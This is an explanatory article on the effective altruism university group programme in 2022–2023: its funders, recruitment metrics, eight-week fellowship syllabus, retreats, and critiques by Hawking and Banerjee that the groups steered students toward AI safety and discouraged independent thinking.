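# The effective altruism university group model and its critics, 2022–2023

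## How the university groups worked and who paid for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and then do it. Some work on global poverty or factory farming, others on pandemics or on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. They place great importance on cause prioritization, the practice of comparing such problems to decide which most deserves work or money. Many of them first encountered the movement in a student club. Between 2021 and 2022, EA funders turned these clubs into a paid recruitment programme with discussion courses, weekend retreats and salaried organizers. In 2022 and 2023, members and former members argued on the EA Forum, a public discussion site, that the programme spent too freely, put off independent thinkers and steered students toward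 AI safety.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and supports its local and university groups. Open Philanthropy was the groups' largest funder. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It announced in November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

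### One student's path

Dave Banerjee, who later wrote the best-known critique of the model, went through nearly every stage of it at Columbia University. Students usually joined through the club fair at the start of the year, but Banerjee heard of Columbia's group from a friend in his first year, along with a rumour that it was a cult. In the spring he took its introductory fellowship, a discussion course of about eight weekly sessions on EA ideas, which Columbia called the Arete Fellowship. He then asked the organizers, the students or graduates, paid or unpaid, who run a group, how he could do more. They told him about EA Global, CEA's main conference, and a retreat for longtermist community builders. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and community building means bringing people into the movement and helping them act on its ideas.

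Three months after his first contact with the group, he was in San Francisco for the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one talks. He went straight from there to the retreat and came home with AI safety as his top priority. He soon became president of the Columbia group, led sessions of the course he had just taken, and hosted a retreat for students from four universities.

Jessica McCurdy, who ran CEA's support for new groups, told organizers in *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022) to recruit broadly at the start of term and then give most of their attention to the few students willing to act on EA ideas. The reasoning was that a person who devotes a career to a carefully chosen problem may do orders of magnitude more good than one who redirects some donations. This is why the groups held many one-to-one talks. McCurdy also warned against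 "sales funnel" tactics and told organizers to let people drift away.

CEA held up Stanford's group as an example to beginners. Kuhan Jeyapragasan took it over in 2019, when it had one real organizer, and writes in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* that a CEA grant paid for about 40 hours of work a week alongside a master's degree. The core members ate together and became close friends, and some shared a house. In the second year, by Jeyapragasan's count, about ten students went from knowing little about EA to planning careers around it. Groups used the term highly engaged EA (HEA) for anyone who had taken up EA ideas enough to shape a career by them, and HEAs were what funders hoped the groups would produce.

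### Why universities

Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for community building, thought top universities were perhaps the best place anywhere to recruit people into EA. CEA quoted Zabel saying so when it advertised for full-time campus staff. Zabel's reason was that nowhere else do so many gifted people, many of whom would later have influence, spend years together at what seemed to be the critical age for adopting new values and career plans. That reason is candid, but it could trouble someone worried about undue influence on the young.

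Survey data also supported this. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose careers it thought unusually promising, and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reported the results in instalments. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to name people who did longtermist work, or wanted to, and whose prospects had improved, in the advisers' view, since mid-2017. The suggested threshold was that an adviser would sacrifice a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization rather than see the person barred from the field. Zabel then screened the names, so the respondents were not a sample of EA members at large. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded. The survey took about three hours, and respondents received a $200 honorarium.

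Respondents rated how much each of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Open Philanthropy explains that each rating was converted to a number, such as 3 for "helped" or minus 1 for "slightly hindered", and the numbers were added up to give "impact points". A weighted version multiplied each person's points by a confidential guess at the value of that person's career. In a closely related count for individual groups, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points that went to groups, or 53% with the weights, according to Open Philanthropy. The published summary gives a range of 40–55%.

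The 40–55% is a share of the credit given to groups, which had only a small share of the total, so it does not mean that groups produced half of the movement's talent. Bergal and Zabel, writing for Open Philanthropy in August 2022, put the groups' share at 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and EA-adjacent sources, with two thirds to three quarters of that going to student groups. Student groups therefore had roughly 4–5% of the total credit, and the four famous universities about 3%. Groups still did well by this measure. No single influence on the list got more than 10% of the points, and when respondents named the few things that had mattered most in their lives, EA groups came up more often than any other item.

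A harder problem is that anyone whom a group had wholly repelled would not have been on the invitation list. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories." The survey therefore could not settle whether groups put off independent thinkers, which is much of what the critics later alleged. It also had no comparison group of similar students at universities without an EA club, so it cannot separate the Oxford group's influence from the effect of Oxford's admissions. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. The four leading groups were older than many of the others. Stanford's ranked among them even though, by CEA's own account, it largely stopped operating in 2016 and had one active member for a few years. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before the big expansion of paid organizing, so the survey is at best evidence for the small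 clubs that came before it.

### What CEA thought a recruit was worth

In autumn 2021 CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, which was to employ organizers full time for at least two years. In its announcement, CEA guessed that the best specialists would help to produce about ten highly engaged people a year, each creating $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career. After discounting future value at 20% a year, CEA estimated the total for the ten at about $80 million.

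The sum works if one multiplies by 0.8 for every year, beginning with the first:

2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁴⁰) ≈ 2 × 4 = $8 million per recruit

(Ordinary discounting at 20%, which divides by 1.2 each year instead, gives about $10 million.) At such a steep rate, the 40 years hardly matter because nearly nine tenths of the value falls in the first ten. If a recruit needs four years to reach a role of that kind, the same method gives a value of about $3.3 million. CEA acknowledged some delay. It also acknowledged that many of these students would have found EA anyway, and expected that adjusting for this would cut the figure "several-fold". Reducing $80 million to a third and applying the four-year delay leaves about $11 million for a year of one organizer's work.

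That would still be an excellent return on a salary. The $2 million figure is the weak point. It came from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization in the movement, that people in the most impactful roles create millions of dollars of value a year. CEA applied it to all ten recruits. If one in ten ends up in such a role and the others do ordinary good work, most of the estimated value disappears, and the announcement doesn't indicate the actual proportion.

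### Growth, and a change of paymaster

CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* (2021) estimated that about 970 people started an eight-week fellowship, in person or online, in the third quarter of 2021, up from 184 in the same quarter of 2020. Part of the rise reflected better tracking, and CEA had participant numbers for only half of the in-person introductory courses, so it used the median for the rest. CEA gave priority to 17 "focus universities", selective institutions whose graduates it expected to be influential, which was the main reason for favoring them. Thirteen of these now had at least one funded organizer, up from six. Most of the posts were part-time, and the 24 grants that CEA approved that quarter added up to 7.4 full-time jobs. In mid-November, Princeton, Caltech and the University of Hong Kong still had no funded organizer.

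Under a planned expansion, at least a dozen top universities would have a Campus Centre by 2024, with office space, a team of full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. Each centre was meant to help at least eight people a year start careers working on the most important problems. A founder could expect to manage a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

The University Group Accelerator Program served everyone else, giving new groups a mentor, training, ready-made materials and stipends. It began with seven groups in 2021. Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) report in *Retrospective* that 63 groups in 21 countries completed it in autumn 2022, and that 104 of their 112 organizers received stipends. Almost 700 people finished an introductory fellowship at these groups in 2022. The organizers of 27 groups claimed 55 to 66 new HEAs that semester. CEA's "very, very rough guess" was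 that 15 to 25 of them, about a third, would not have become HEAs without a group. CEA was by then sceptical of the HEA count. The next cohort had only 27 groups, and in late 2023 CEA merged the accelerator into a mentoring programme for both new and established groups.

In 2022 CEA closed the Campus Specialist programme, which had run for less than a year, and referred organizers at focus universities to Open Philanthropy for funding. The head of CEA's groups team said the main reason was a lack of focus, because CEA had tried to serve elite campuses, new groups and city groups at once and had served the elite campuses least well. Organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from elsewhere at 5.1, though CEA had divided its own services into more categories, which may have lowered its average. Weekly management calls by video had also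 worked less well than hoped. CEA feared that it discouraged others from trying things by seeming to own the field, and it thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund ambitious groups. It stressed that the change was tactical and that it still believed in campus work.

Open Philanthropy's replacement, the University Organizer Fellowship, paid organizers and covered group expenses at any university, but didn't provide its own mentoring or retreats. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. That month the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker, announced that it was ending most of its university funding.

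The handover gave the groups a main funder with a declared interest in which problems students ended up working on. Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship from its longtermist budget, and Bergal and Zabel hoped to see student groups devoted directly to AI safety or to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They continued to fund general EA groups, including ones focused mainly on present-day problems. They also ranked truth-seeking above ambition in an organizer, reasoning that an energetic organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas could misrepresent them to more people.

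### From the first critiques to Banerjee's post

In the spring of 2022, long posts on the EA Forum criticized the groups' spending and the way they dealt with newcomers. McCurdy, of CEA, listed one of them, "Bad Omens in Current Community Building", among the posts that had influenced or prompted the written advice to organizers that July.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's most prominent supporters, and people had expected the FTX Foundation to become one of the movement's biggest funders. A year later, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) collected the public figures in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* The EA newsletter had gone from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150, new pledges to give away income had fallen by about 70%, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's online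 courses had mostly shrunk.

The damage FTX's collapse did to EA's reputation is harder to see on campus. West (2023) reported in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* that university organizers polled in May 2023 rated their worry about their group's image at 3.8 out of 10, and that only 13 of 233 students who had heard of EA mentioned FTX. A commenter reasonably objected that asking students what EA means and where they heard of it will miss many who think less of it because of the scandal.

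The most concrete campus numbers come from the Netherlands. In a reply to Leong's *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (2024), James Herbert counted about 291 completions of Dutch university introductory fellowships in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. But 2022 was a peak. Herbert's *Updates from the Dutch EA community* (2023) shows that completions of all introductory programmes in the country rose from 45 in 2021 to 400 in 2022, while the number of university groups rose from 1 to 13. Organizers also told Herbert that interest in AI safety programmes was strong, so some students may have joined those instead. Groups could recover, at least with help. Joris reported that groups given extra support in a later CEA pilot averaged 32 applications for the introductory course, up from 14 a year earlier.

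Banerjee published "University EA Groups Need Fixing" in August 2023. He had recently left the movement and resigned as president of Columbia's group after a year. He argued that groups had poor epistemics (the movement's term for how well people form and test beliefs), that retreats could be manipulative, and that paying student organizers might do harm. He drew mostly on his experience at Columbia and otherwise on conversations with organizers at other selective American universities, and he did not claim to have a complete picture. He admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had first intended and that his week-by-week sketch of the course was exaggerated. He also suspected that he overrated the influence of discussion leaders, since most students who became highly engaged already held views close to EA's when they arrived.

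## The introductory fellowship and whether it steered students

Much of the argument over how the groups shaped members' opinions concerns the introductory fellowship and the few weeks after it. Students typically met in groups of three to ten, according to the EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* entry, and many local groups used the course as an early or middle part of their "funnel", the path from first contact to deep involvement.

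Student facilitators ran the discussions, and many had only recently finished the course themselves. According to *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, by an organizer at the University of Pennsylvania, groups read the application forms, perhaps held a half-hour interview, and then often put the students they thought most promising into one cohort with the best facilitator. On this account, the course both introduced the ideas and let organizers screen for promising people. Yale's organizers concluded that their own way of selecting applicants had not worked, and at the London School of Economics interview scores only weakly predicted how students would do.

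CEA put the course's average completion rate in early 2021 at about 81%, counting anyone who attended at least six of the eight sessions as having completed it.

### The eight weeks

In 2022 CEA rewrote the syllabus as the fourth edition of its *EA Handbook*. Groups could adapt it, though many stayed close to it. The Williams College group, for example, told applicants that its Introductory Fellowship would "more or less follow" the standard curriculum.

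| Week | Title | Main subject | Core reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Effectiveness Mindset | Trade-offs in helping others | 97 min |
| 2 | Differences in Impact | Comparing charities, global poverty | 84 min |
| 3 | Radical Empathy | Whose welfare counts, farmed animals | 113 min |
| 4 | Our Final Century? | Existential risk | 132 min |
| 5 | What Could the Future Hold? And Why Care? | Longtermism | 59 min |
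| 6 | Smarter Than Us | Advanced AI | 115 min |
| 7 | What Do You Think? | Participants' own doubts and criticisms | 98 min |
| 8 | Putting It Into Practice | Careers and next steps | 50 min |

Weeks four to six account for 306 of the 748 minutes, or about 41%. CEA roughly estimated that half of the content was about general principles, 30% about longtermism and existential risk, 10% about animal welfare and 10% about global health. By that estimate, three fifths of the material on particular causes was about longtermism and existential risk.

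CEA gave two reasons for the course's emphasis on longtermism. AI risk takes longer to explain than bednets, and CEA wanted the course to reflect roughly what long-standing members believed. It had the impression that these members would give more than 60% of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes. It also worried that newcomers would "read the room" and work out what they were meant to believe. To counter this, it added critical readings, though only in the optional section, and gave week seven to the students' own views. The piece chosen to criticize longtermism was a short account of personal disagreements, and its writer was "a bit appalled" that the movement had nothing better to offer newcomers.

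The advice to facilitators was similarly mixed. *Running Program Sessions*, a guide apparently written for an earlier version of the syllabus, has plenty of good advice against preaching. It says facilitators should help participants talk to each other and, when everyone agrees, ask why they might all be wrong. But some of its discussion questions include the answer. In week one, students consider a doctor, James Orbinski, who had to choose which patients to treat when there were too many casualties. They are asked whether it follows that we should prioritize as he did, and the answer given is "Yes!" For objections to longtermism, the guide refers facilitators to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which rebuts them, so someone who learned the objections this way would know them only as longtermists present them.

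After the eight-week course, organizers tried to keep the keenest students involved. By early 2021, CEA had noticed that many people did little after finishing the course, so it tested career workshops and supported a more advanced course and student projects. In *Why student groups should run summer fellowships*, Yale's group described asking its most promising graduates to lead the next round. Four from its summer course did, and four went on the autumn retreat.

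### Hawking's argument about who leaves

Theo Hawking's "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" (2022) explains how a programme like this could do harm without anyone intending it. Hawking had known about EA for years before university but found the student group off-putting from the start. It advertised walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which seemed to Hawking to be trying too hard. Acquaintances said EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income. Hawking eventually came round through older members who never tried to convert anyone.

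The argument starts from the groups' target, which was to produce highly engaged EAs (HEAs). HEAs are much easier to recognize and count than, for example, civil servants who have thought seriously about the ideas and would take a call from someone in the movement. Hawking invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. The people who set the strategy wanted a bigger movement that also reasoned well, but by the time this goal reached a second-year student running a group, it had become something like making other people enthusiastic and having more HEAs by the end of the year.

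Hawking then imagines two students at their first session. Alice has argued with communists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and she is used to hearing arguments from strangers that she can't answer on the spot. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, don't really reply, and build the rest of the session on them. Bob came to university feeling aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him and he wants them to be right, but he doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong.

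An organizer who needs HEAs will be tempted to spend the next hour with Bob, and in a single case that could be the right decision. But if hundreds of organizers make it, the movement gradually fills with people like Bob and loses people with abilities it says it needs. EA leaders had recently ranked technical skill in AI below policy expertise, management and the ability to work out what matters most. A friend of Hawking's at another university had an experience like Alice's. The friend raised objections in the first session and was thanked, but got no satisfactory answer, and the course went on as if the matter were settled.

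Rapid growth would make the problem worse. Hawking gives the example of a method that yields ten HEAs a year, two of whom go on to use it themselves. If each organizer stops after a year, the method brings in 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 people over five years. Just over half of the 310 would then be in their first year, and all of them would trace back to one organizer's idea of a good recruit.

The organizers would probably not notice what they were losing. People who walk out of an introductory talk don't have to explain why, and a vague excuse is the easiest to give. Those who stay away because of a rumour don't appear in the figures. Hawking suggested giving dropouts pizza in exchange for their honest opinion, which seems cheap given what organizers might learn.

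Some of the complaints were that organizers read prepared scripts to newcomers and recorded details of private conversations in contact databases without asking. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. CEA was also interested in contact databases, and said in *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) that it planned to test contact-management software with two university groups, partly to make its outreach more personal.

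### How many students thought it was a cult?

Hawking reported that mathematicians at the same university commonly called EA a cult, including one friend who had apparently never been to an event. In London in 2018, someone told EA organizers that their free books also made EA seem like a cult, and compared the books to free Bibles.

A Cambridge organizer replied to Hawking with a rough count. At that year's freshers' fair, people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether EA was a cult after leaving its table. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people passed through the fair, so these roughly thirty students made up 1–1.5% of them. The figure is hard to interpret because many of them may never have stopped at the EA table, which would make the share among its visitors higher, and some students will have had the same thought without saying it.

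The results of a survey that CEA commissioned in early 2021 were much more favorable. Between 10% and 15% of the American college students surveyed had heard of EA, and almost all who had an impression of it had a good one. But very few respondents came from highly ranked universities, where CEA was concentrating its effort, and the survey took place before most of the expansion.

One reader of "Bad Omens" was unwilling to change course over a few sarcastic teenagers, and objected that Alice and Bob, the post's hypothetical students, were pure speculation. One could as easily invent Cindy, an independent-minded sceptic who joins EA, and Dennis, an aimless believer who joins the club at the next table. Some sceptics like Cindy do seem to have joined. McCurdy, an organizer at Yale before she joined CEA, later wrote that she loved how sceptical her group was about everything.

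The objection is a good one. Hawking showed how the movement could lose critics but had only a handful of cases, and asked readers whether a movement that was losing its critics would look any different from the present one. If it wouldn't, that is a reason to interview the people who left, not to assume the worst about them. The Penn organizer's account does give Hawking some support, though. The organizer wrote that uninterested students, and those who kept promoting a pet cause, "naturally drop off" during a weekly course, and that this was often good for the discussion. An organizer who thinks this way is unlikely to ask dropouts what went wrong.

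### Banerjee's five students

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee argued that the course was presented as an inquiry into how to do the most good, but that nearly all the students who stayed involved afterward had reached the same answer. Every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who were already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology.

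Banerjee's best evidence comes from a cohort of five that he led. When he asked them in the final week to name the most pressing problem, two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had never studied or worked on AI. Banerjee encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

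As a commenter pointed out, two students out of five favouring AI safety at the end of the course is not very strong evidence of groupthink. If anything, it suggests that three weeks on the far future left most of the students unconvinced. It is more revealing that the two students Banerjee then pursued both favoured AI safety. A group can fill up with AI safety people in this way even if the course never changes anyone's mind.

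That is why his caveat that the keenest students mostly arrived with a similar outlook only partly weakens his case. It is evidence against the course converting people, but it fits very well with the course selecting them, which was half of Banerjee's complaint.

The other half was social reward. After his first retreat, people approved when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why. Once he had doubts, he had to explain himself. Commenters disagreed about how common this was. Several remembered senior members pressing them hard on their reasons for worrying about AI. One of them thought the uncritical approval came mostly from group leaders and other students, which would reconcile the two accounts.

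Another commenter described "an almost identical experience" at a different university. This student had helped restart the club but left because others would not engage with criticism of AI safety. Members who prioritized AI seemed to get recognition and funding more easily, and the student felt sure that CEA would have provided funding in return for a lie about priorities, though this was never tested. Someone else had met a newcomer who said they "should" think AI safety was the top cause. When asked what they actually thought, the newcomer said mental health. This is one person's story, but it is what CEA had feared when it wrote the syllabus.

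A comment thread under a critical post will attract people with similar grievances, but some commenters reported better experiences. One had sat in on seminars at Ivy League universities and found the students' evaluation of the arguments fairly sophisticated. The organizer of the group at Waterloo, in Canada, recognized none of Banerjee's description and suggested that the title should have been "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". Waterloo's members built things like a cheap air purifier and a donations advice site, whether or not they identified with EA. The group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, so its example is weak evidence about the course, though it does show that a group could do without one.

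Banerjee argued less convincingly that something had probably gone wrong if a student with no background in AI chose AI safety after eight weeks. Nobody expects a student to have studied climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. He tried to limit the point to causes outside the mainstream, but, as a commenter replied, this amounts to deferring to wider society, whose priorities didn't come from a very reliable process either. Another commenter proposed a better test, which was whether the students could explain their choice in their own words.

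Others asked whether it was even bad for AI to dominate. If work on AI does the most good by a wide margin, it should get far more attention than other causes, and a group that treated them all alike would be making a mistake. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint that groups advertised an open question while steering people toward an approved conclusion. Someone could believe that AI deserves most of the movement's money and still want the groups to be honest about their purpose. One commenter suggested doing this by funding AI groups that didn't claim to cover everything.

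It is less clear that a different syllabus would have helped. A new organizer wanted to cut the course to six weeks and make the longtermist material optional. Someone from another group objected that newcomers would then find AI jobs all over EA careers sites and wonder why nobody had mentioned the subject. A member of CEA's online courses team promised to consider adding material on deference and groupthink, but guessed that much of the trouble came from how people behaved towards each other. Similarly, a facilitator of those courses thought participants found it easier to defend their own opinions without a local hierarchy to impress, and they went on to work on climate change and new charities as well as AI. Nobody had systematically compared the two settings, though it would have been fairly easy to do.

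### Screening the organizers

McCurdy replied to Banerjee that CEA shared his worry about epistemics and was already screening for it. Interviewers gave prospective organizers several counterarguments to test whether they understood their own claims. She wrote that one of the most common reasons for rejecting a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without really understanding them. She admitted that the screening had false positives, and that CEA sometimes accepted people who didn't yet grasp important arguments, because students are there to learn.

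CEA's review of that summer's work supports her account. CEA judged that most of the applicants it rejected were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. It had also raised its standards, though it attributed this to a fall in funding.

Screening of this kind should keep out facilitators who can only repeat slogans, but it doesn't help Alice, who was never going to apply. It also doesn't stop an organizer who knows every objection to longtermism from inviting only longtermists to the next event.

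### A separate home for AI safety

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, also replied. He had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups made this worse because it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. This is Hawking's point about Goodhart's law. His main proposal was a separate movement for AI safety, which he feared would otherwise "end up eating EA".

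Some commenters disliked the idea. One had come to AI safety through EA principles and thought it would be perverse to push such people out. Another worried that a split would leave each side with less intellectual diversity, since the two groups at least still met at the same conferences.

The student groups did separate, at least formally, though not only because of MacAskill. Open Philanthropy had wanted separate groups since 2022, and by September 2023 CEA was supporting a few as an experiment. In 2024 CEA ran a pilot program for them, which it spun out in August as an independent organization, Kairos. Kairos's first independent round took in 35 people from 31 groups. CEA said it was responding to demand and wanted to concentrate on "principles-first" EA groups.

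In the summer of 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its funding of AI safety student groups to Kairos as well. Kairos combined the money with mentoring in a new programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, and directed EA groups to CEA. A student at a university with both kinds of group could now join one that was openly about AI and another that, in theory, favoured no particular cause.

CEA defines a principles-first group as one that teaches ideas such as impartiality and the need for trade-offs and is not attached to a particular cause. It supports these groups mainly through the Organizer Support Program, which provides three weeks of mentoring before term that often continues through the semester. The program served 189 organizers from 34 countries in 2024 and more than 100 university groups in 2025. CEA's groups team opened applications again for spring 2026.

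CEA is also giving top universities special attention again. In July 2024 it began a pilot with ten groups, at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. By the 2026–27 academic year, it wants each group to have at least 50 students a year completing the introductory fellowship and at least eight new highly engaged people taking significant action. Eight a year was also the goal for the Campus Centres planned in 2021. CEA added that it didn't want organizers to "naively optimize" for these numbers, and that the groups were now a long way from the days of overzealous organizers. That may well be right, but Hawking was worried about how busy students behave when they have to meet even a sensible target.

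In *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026), CEA reported that it had revived several of the pilot groups in 2025, including its former model group at Stanford. The number of participants across CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% at every level of engagement, after two years of decline, and CEA aimed for another 10–15% in 2026. These figures measure how deeply people were involved but not which causes they chose, so they can't show whether a principles-first group produces a wider range of answers than Banerjee's did.

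## Retreats and whether they weakened judgment

Students who had enjoyed the introductory course often went on a retreat next, usually a weekend with other members of the movement in a rented house or retreat centre. Yale's group ran three between autumn 2018 and autumn 2019. It published its notes for new organizers as *Yale Retreat Handover Doc*, and other groups borrowed from them, although Yale's group did not claim to know the best way to run a retreat.

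### Two weekends in spring 2022

Organizers at Northwestern, Chicago, Michigan and Wisconsin–Madison used Yale's timeline to plan a joint retreat for 8–10 April 2022. They first meant to invite only promising new members, most of whom had just finished the introductory course. On advice from McCurdy and others, they gave half of the roughly 40 places to people who were already committed, such as organizers from other campuses and working professionals. They mainly wanted to produce more highly engaged EAs (HEAs), but also to get a closer look at which students were most promising.

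The organizers spent around 80 hours preparing the retreat. While drafting the schedule, they checked whether it would "peak" at the careers workshop. They set aside Friday for participants to get to know each other. Saturday was about careers, with a panel of professionals, time to start on new plans, and a workshop led by an adviser from 80,000 Hours, who had caught COVID and appeared by video. The organizers also paired people in advance for compulsory one-to-one conversations. Two people tested positive on Sunday morning, so the organizers cancelled the rest of the retreat.

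Harvard's group spent only 10 to 12 hours organising a spring retreat for about 32 people, because it used a centre that provided food and already had workshops prepared. On Saturday afternoon, attendees could join sessions on AI policy and forecasting or go on one-to-one walks instead. In the evening they held "Hamming circles", in which small groups talk through each member's most important problem, and then used a hot tub and a fire pit.

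Most retreats were fairly cheap. In 2024 a CEA intern reviewed 15 that CEA had funded, nearly half of them before FTX collapsed. The median university retreat had 15 people and received $2,061 from CEA, according to Farestvedt (2024), in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*. Dividing one median by the other gives about $140 a head, not counting participants' fees or other funding. (The figures for national retreats, a median of $6,202 and an average of $2,755, can't both be right, because the average of positive amounts is never less than half the median.) Venues accounted for about 60% of the total, and in most cases people cooked for themselves.

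### Levin's case for more retreats

Trevor Levin, an organizer at Harvard, argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022) that retreats should be a top priority for groups, and perhaps the top one. People at conferences kept telling Levin that they had more or less accepted EA's arguments about which problems mattered most, but had carried on with their other work. They said that going on a retreat then made them realize they ought to change their lives. Levin thought a day or two away could do what otherwise took months or years.

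Levin argued that students hear about EA in something like a classroom, where they are used to discussing ideas without acting on them, and that high achievers choose careers largely by asking what sort of person they are. Levin had thought of himself as a public policy generalist, and needed to feel safe giving that up. A retreat offers time to reflect and the company of people who have already made a similar change. Levin therefore wanted newcomers to make up less than half of the group, and recommended at least one night away, preferably two, with plenty of unplanned time and ideally a view of the horizon.

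A commenter asked how many people really changed their plans after retreats, having made many connections at them but not become more ambitious or productive. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that the typical person became slightly more interested in EA and that 5–10% substantially shifted their priorities. That would be two or three people at Harvard's retreat.

People who tell such stories at EA conferences are the ones for whom the retreat worked, so Levin's sample has the same fault as Open Philanthropy's survey. Levin's guess also came with an example of a major shift that does not fit the argument well. Helping people act on what they already believe seems fairly harmless, but the person in the example arrives thinking that EA is a good way to approach climate policy and leaves alarmed about existential risk. That person has changed their mind over a weekend about which problem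 matters most, which is the kind of change Banerjee distrusted.

### What the attendees reported

Thirty people answered the Midwest organizers' survey before the retreat and 15 afterwards. All 15 thought the weekend was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done instead, and 11 thought it was at least three times as good. Among the newer members, the average number of people in EA they would feel comfortable asking for a favour rose from 6.4 to 12.5.

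Newer members' career plans barely changed after the retreat. Beforehand, 15 of the 21 who answered (71%) put their chance of pursuing a high-impact career at 60% or more. Afterwards, four of seven (57%) did, but with only seven answers, one person accounts for 14 percentage points. Two respondents worried about dogmatism, and one worried about not having many worries about EA.

Farestvedt interviewed 11 organizers and only four ordinary attendees, and also read feedback forms from the retreats. The forms differed between retreats, and people had mostly filled them in on the last day. Attendees most often mentioned deeper friendships. Many also said that they learned more about particular causes or came to take them more seriously. The most impressive results included a new AI safety group and someone whom an AI safety organization later hired. Newer members got more out of retreats than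 people who had been before. Students said they would otherwise have studied or taken the weekend off, and the organizers' coursework generally suffered.

These attendees had chosen to go, and in the Midwest many were already committed before they arrived. Their scores are decent evidence that people enjoyed the retreats and made friends, which matters in a student club, but they don't measure whether anyone's reasoning improved. A student won over by a bad argument will probably rate a retreat about as highly as one won over by a good argument. Banerjee left his first retreat convinced and took several months to change his mind, so he might well have counted as a success based on a form filled in on the last day. Asking people six months later for the best objection to their new view would have been more informative.

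### Banerjee's argument

Banerjee wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that he felt "totally lost" at that retreat in 2022. People kept bringing up strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said they made sense. After each conversation he knew he shouldn't change his mind too much. But almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and in the end he believed them.

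Banerjee concluded that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system", and he thought this would happen to many newcomers. Newcomers who disagree with the organizers stand out in an unfamiliar place, he argued, so they are likely to keep quiet or play down their doubts in order to belong. People who know far more than they do make confident claims, and newcomers have no time to read opposing arguments because the whole point of the trip is to talk to people. They have to take the claims on trust, and they become more confident in them before checking any. If they do check the claims at home, any contrary evidence has to overcome that added confidence.

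Some support for this comes from people who liked retreats. The Midwest organizers thought that even a few guests who didn't take EA ideas seriously could spoil the atmosphere, an attitude that is unlikely to have made such guests more comfortable. At a retreat for British university organizers, several people enjoyed the company so much that they didn't want to sleep. A commenter on Banerjee's post wrote that his description matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly", and that they had thought they were the only one who felt that way.

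Banerjee could have said more about who was invited. His retreat was for longtermist community builders, most of whom would probably have told him that AI safety came first whether or not that was true. Because the invitations had already selected for that opinion, hearing it from the twentieth person should hardly have moved him more than hearing it from the first, though this is hard to remember when twenty friendly, clever people agree over dinner.

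The last step of the argument is less convincing. Raised confidence makes later checking harder, but Banerjee recovered after rereading some critical posts, including Hawking's. A good lecture course or the first week of a new job can also leave people believing things they haven't checked.

The retreat that Banerjee later hosted complicates his case. Everyone there was new to EA, and he thought the social side went well. But he hadn't convinced anyone to take EA seriously, and he felt he had failed, even though he knew that persuading people wasn't necessarily the goal. His reaction shows how much pressure organizers feel. The result also suggests that an unfamiliar place and a full schedule aren't enough to convert people. The retreat that changed Banerjee's own mind was full of people who already believed in EA. Two cases prove little, but if the company matters more than the setting,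 then keeping newcomers in the minority, as Levin advises, is what makes retreats persuasive and also what should worry people about them.

### Taking ideas seriously

Banerjee's deeper complaint was about "taking ideas seriously", a habit the movement admires. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, the phrase means noticing when a new idea ought to have major consequences. Banerjee quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks this is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, or at least the last skill anyone should learn. In his view, people first need to be able to tell which ideas are correct, and until then a reluctance to act on clever arguments protects them.

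Levin saw the same reluctance as an obstacle that keeps students from living by what they already accept. Both views can be right about different students. A student who has spent a year on the arguments for working on AI and still can't bring herself to change courses may need a retreat, while one who first heard them a month ago probably needs to read more.

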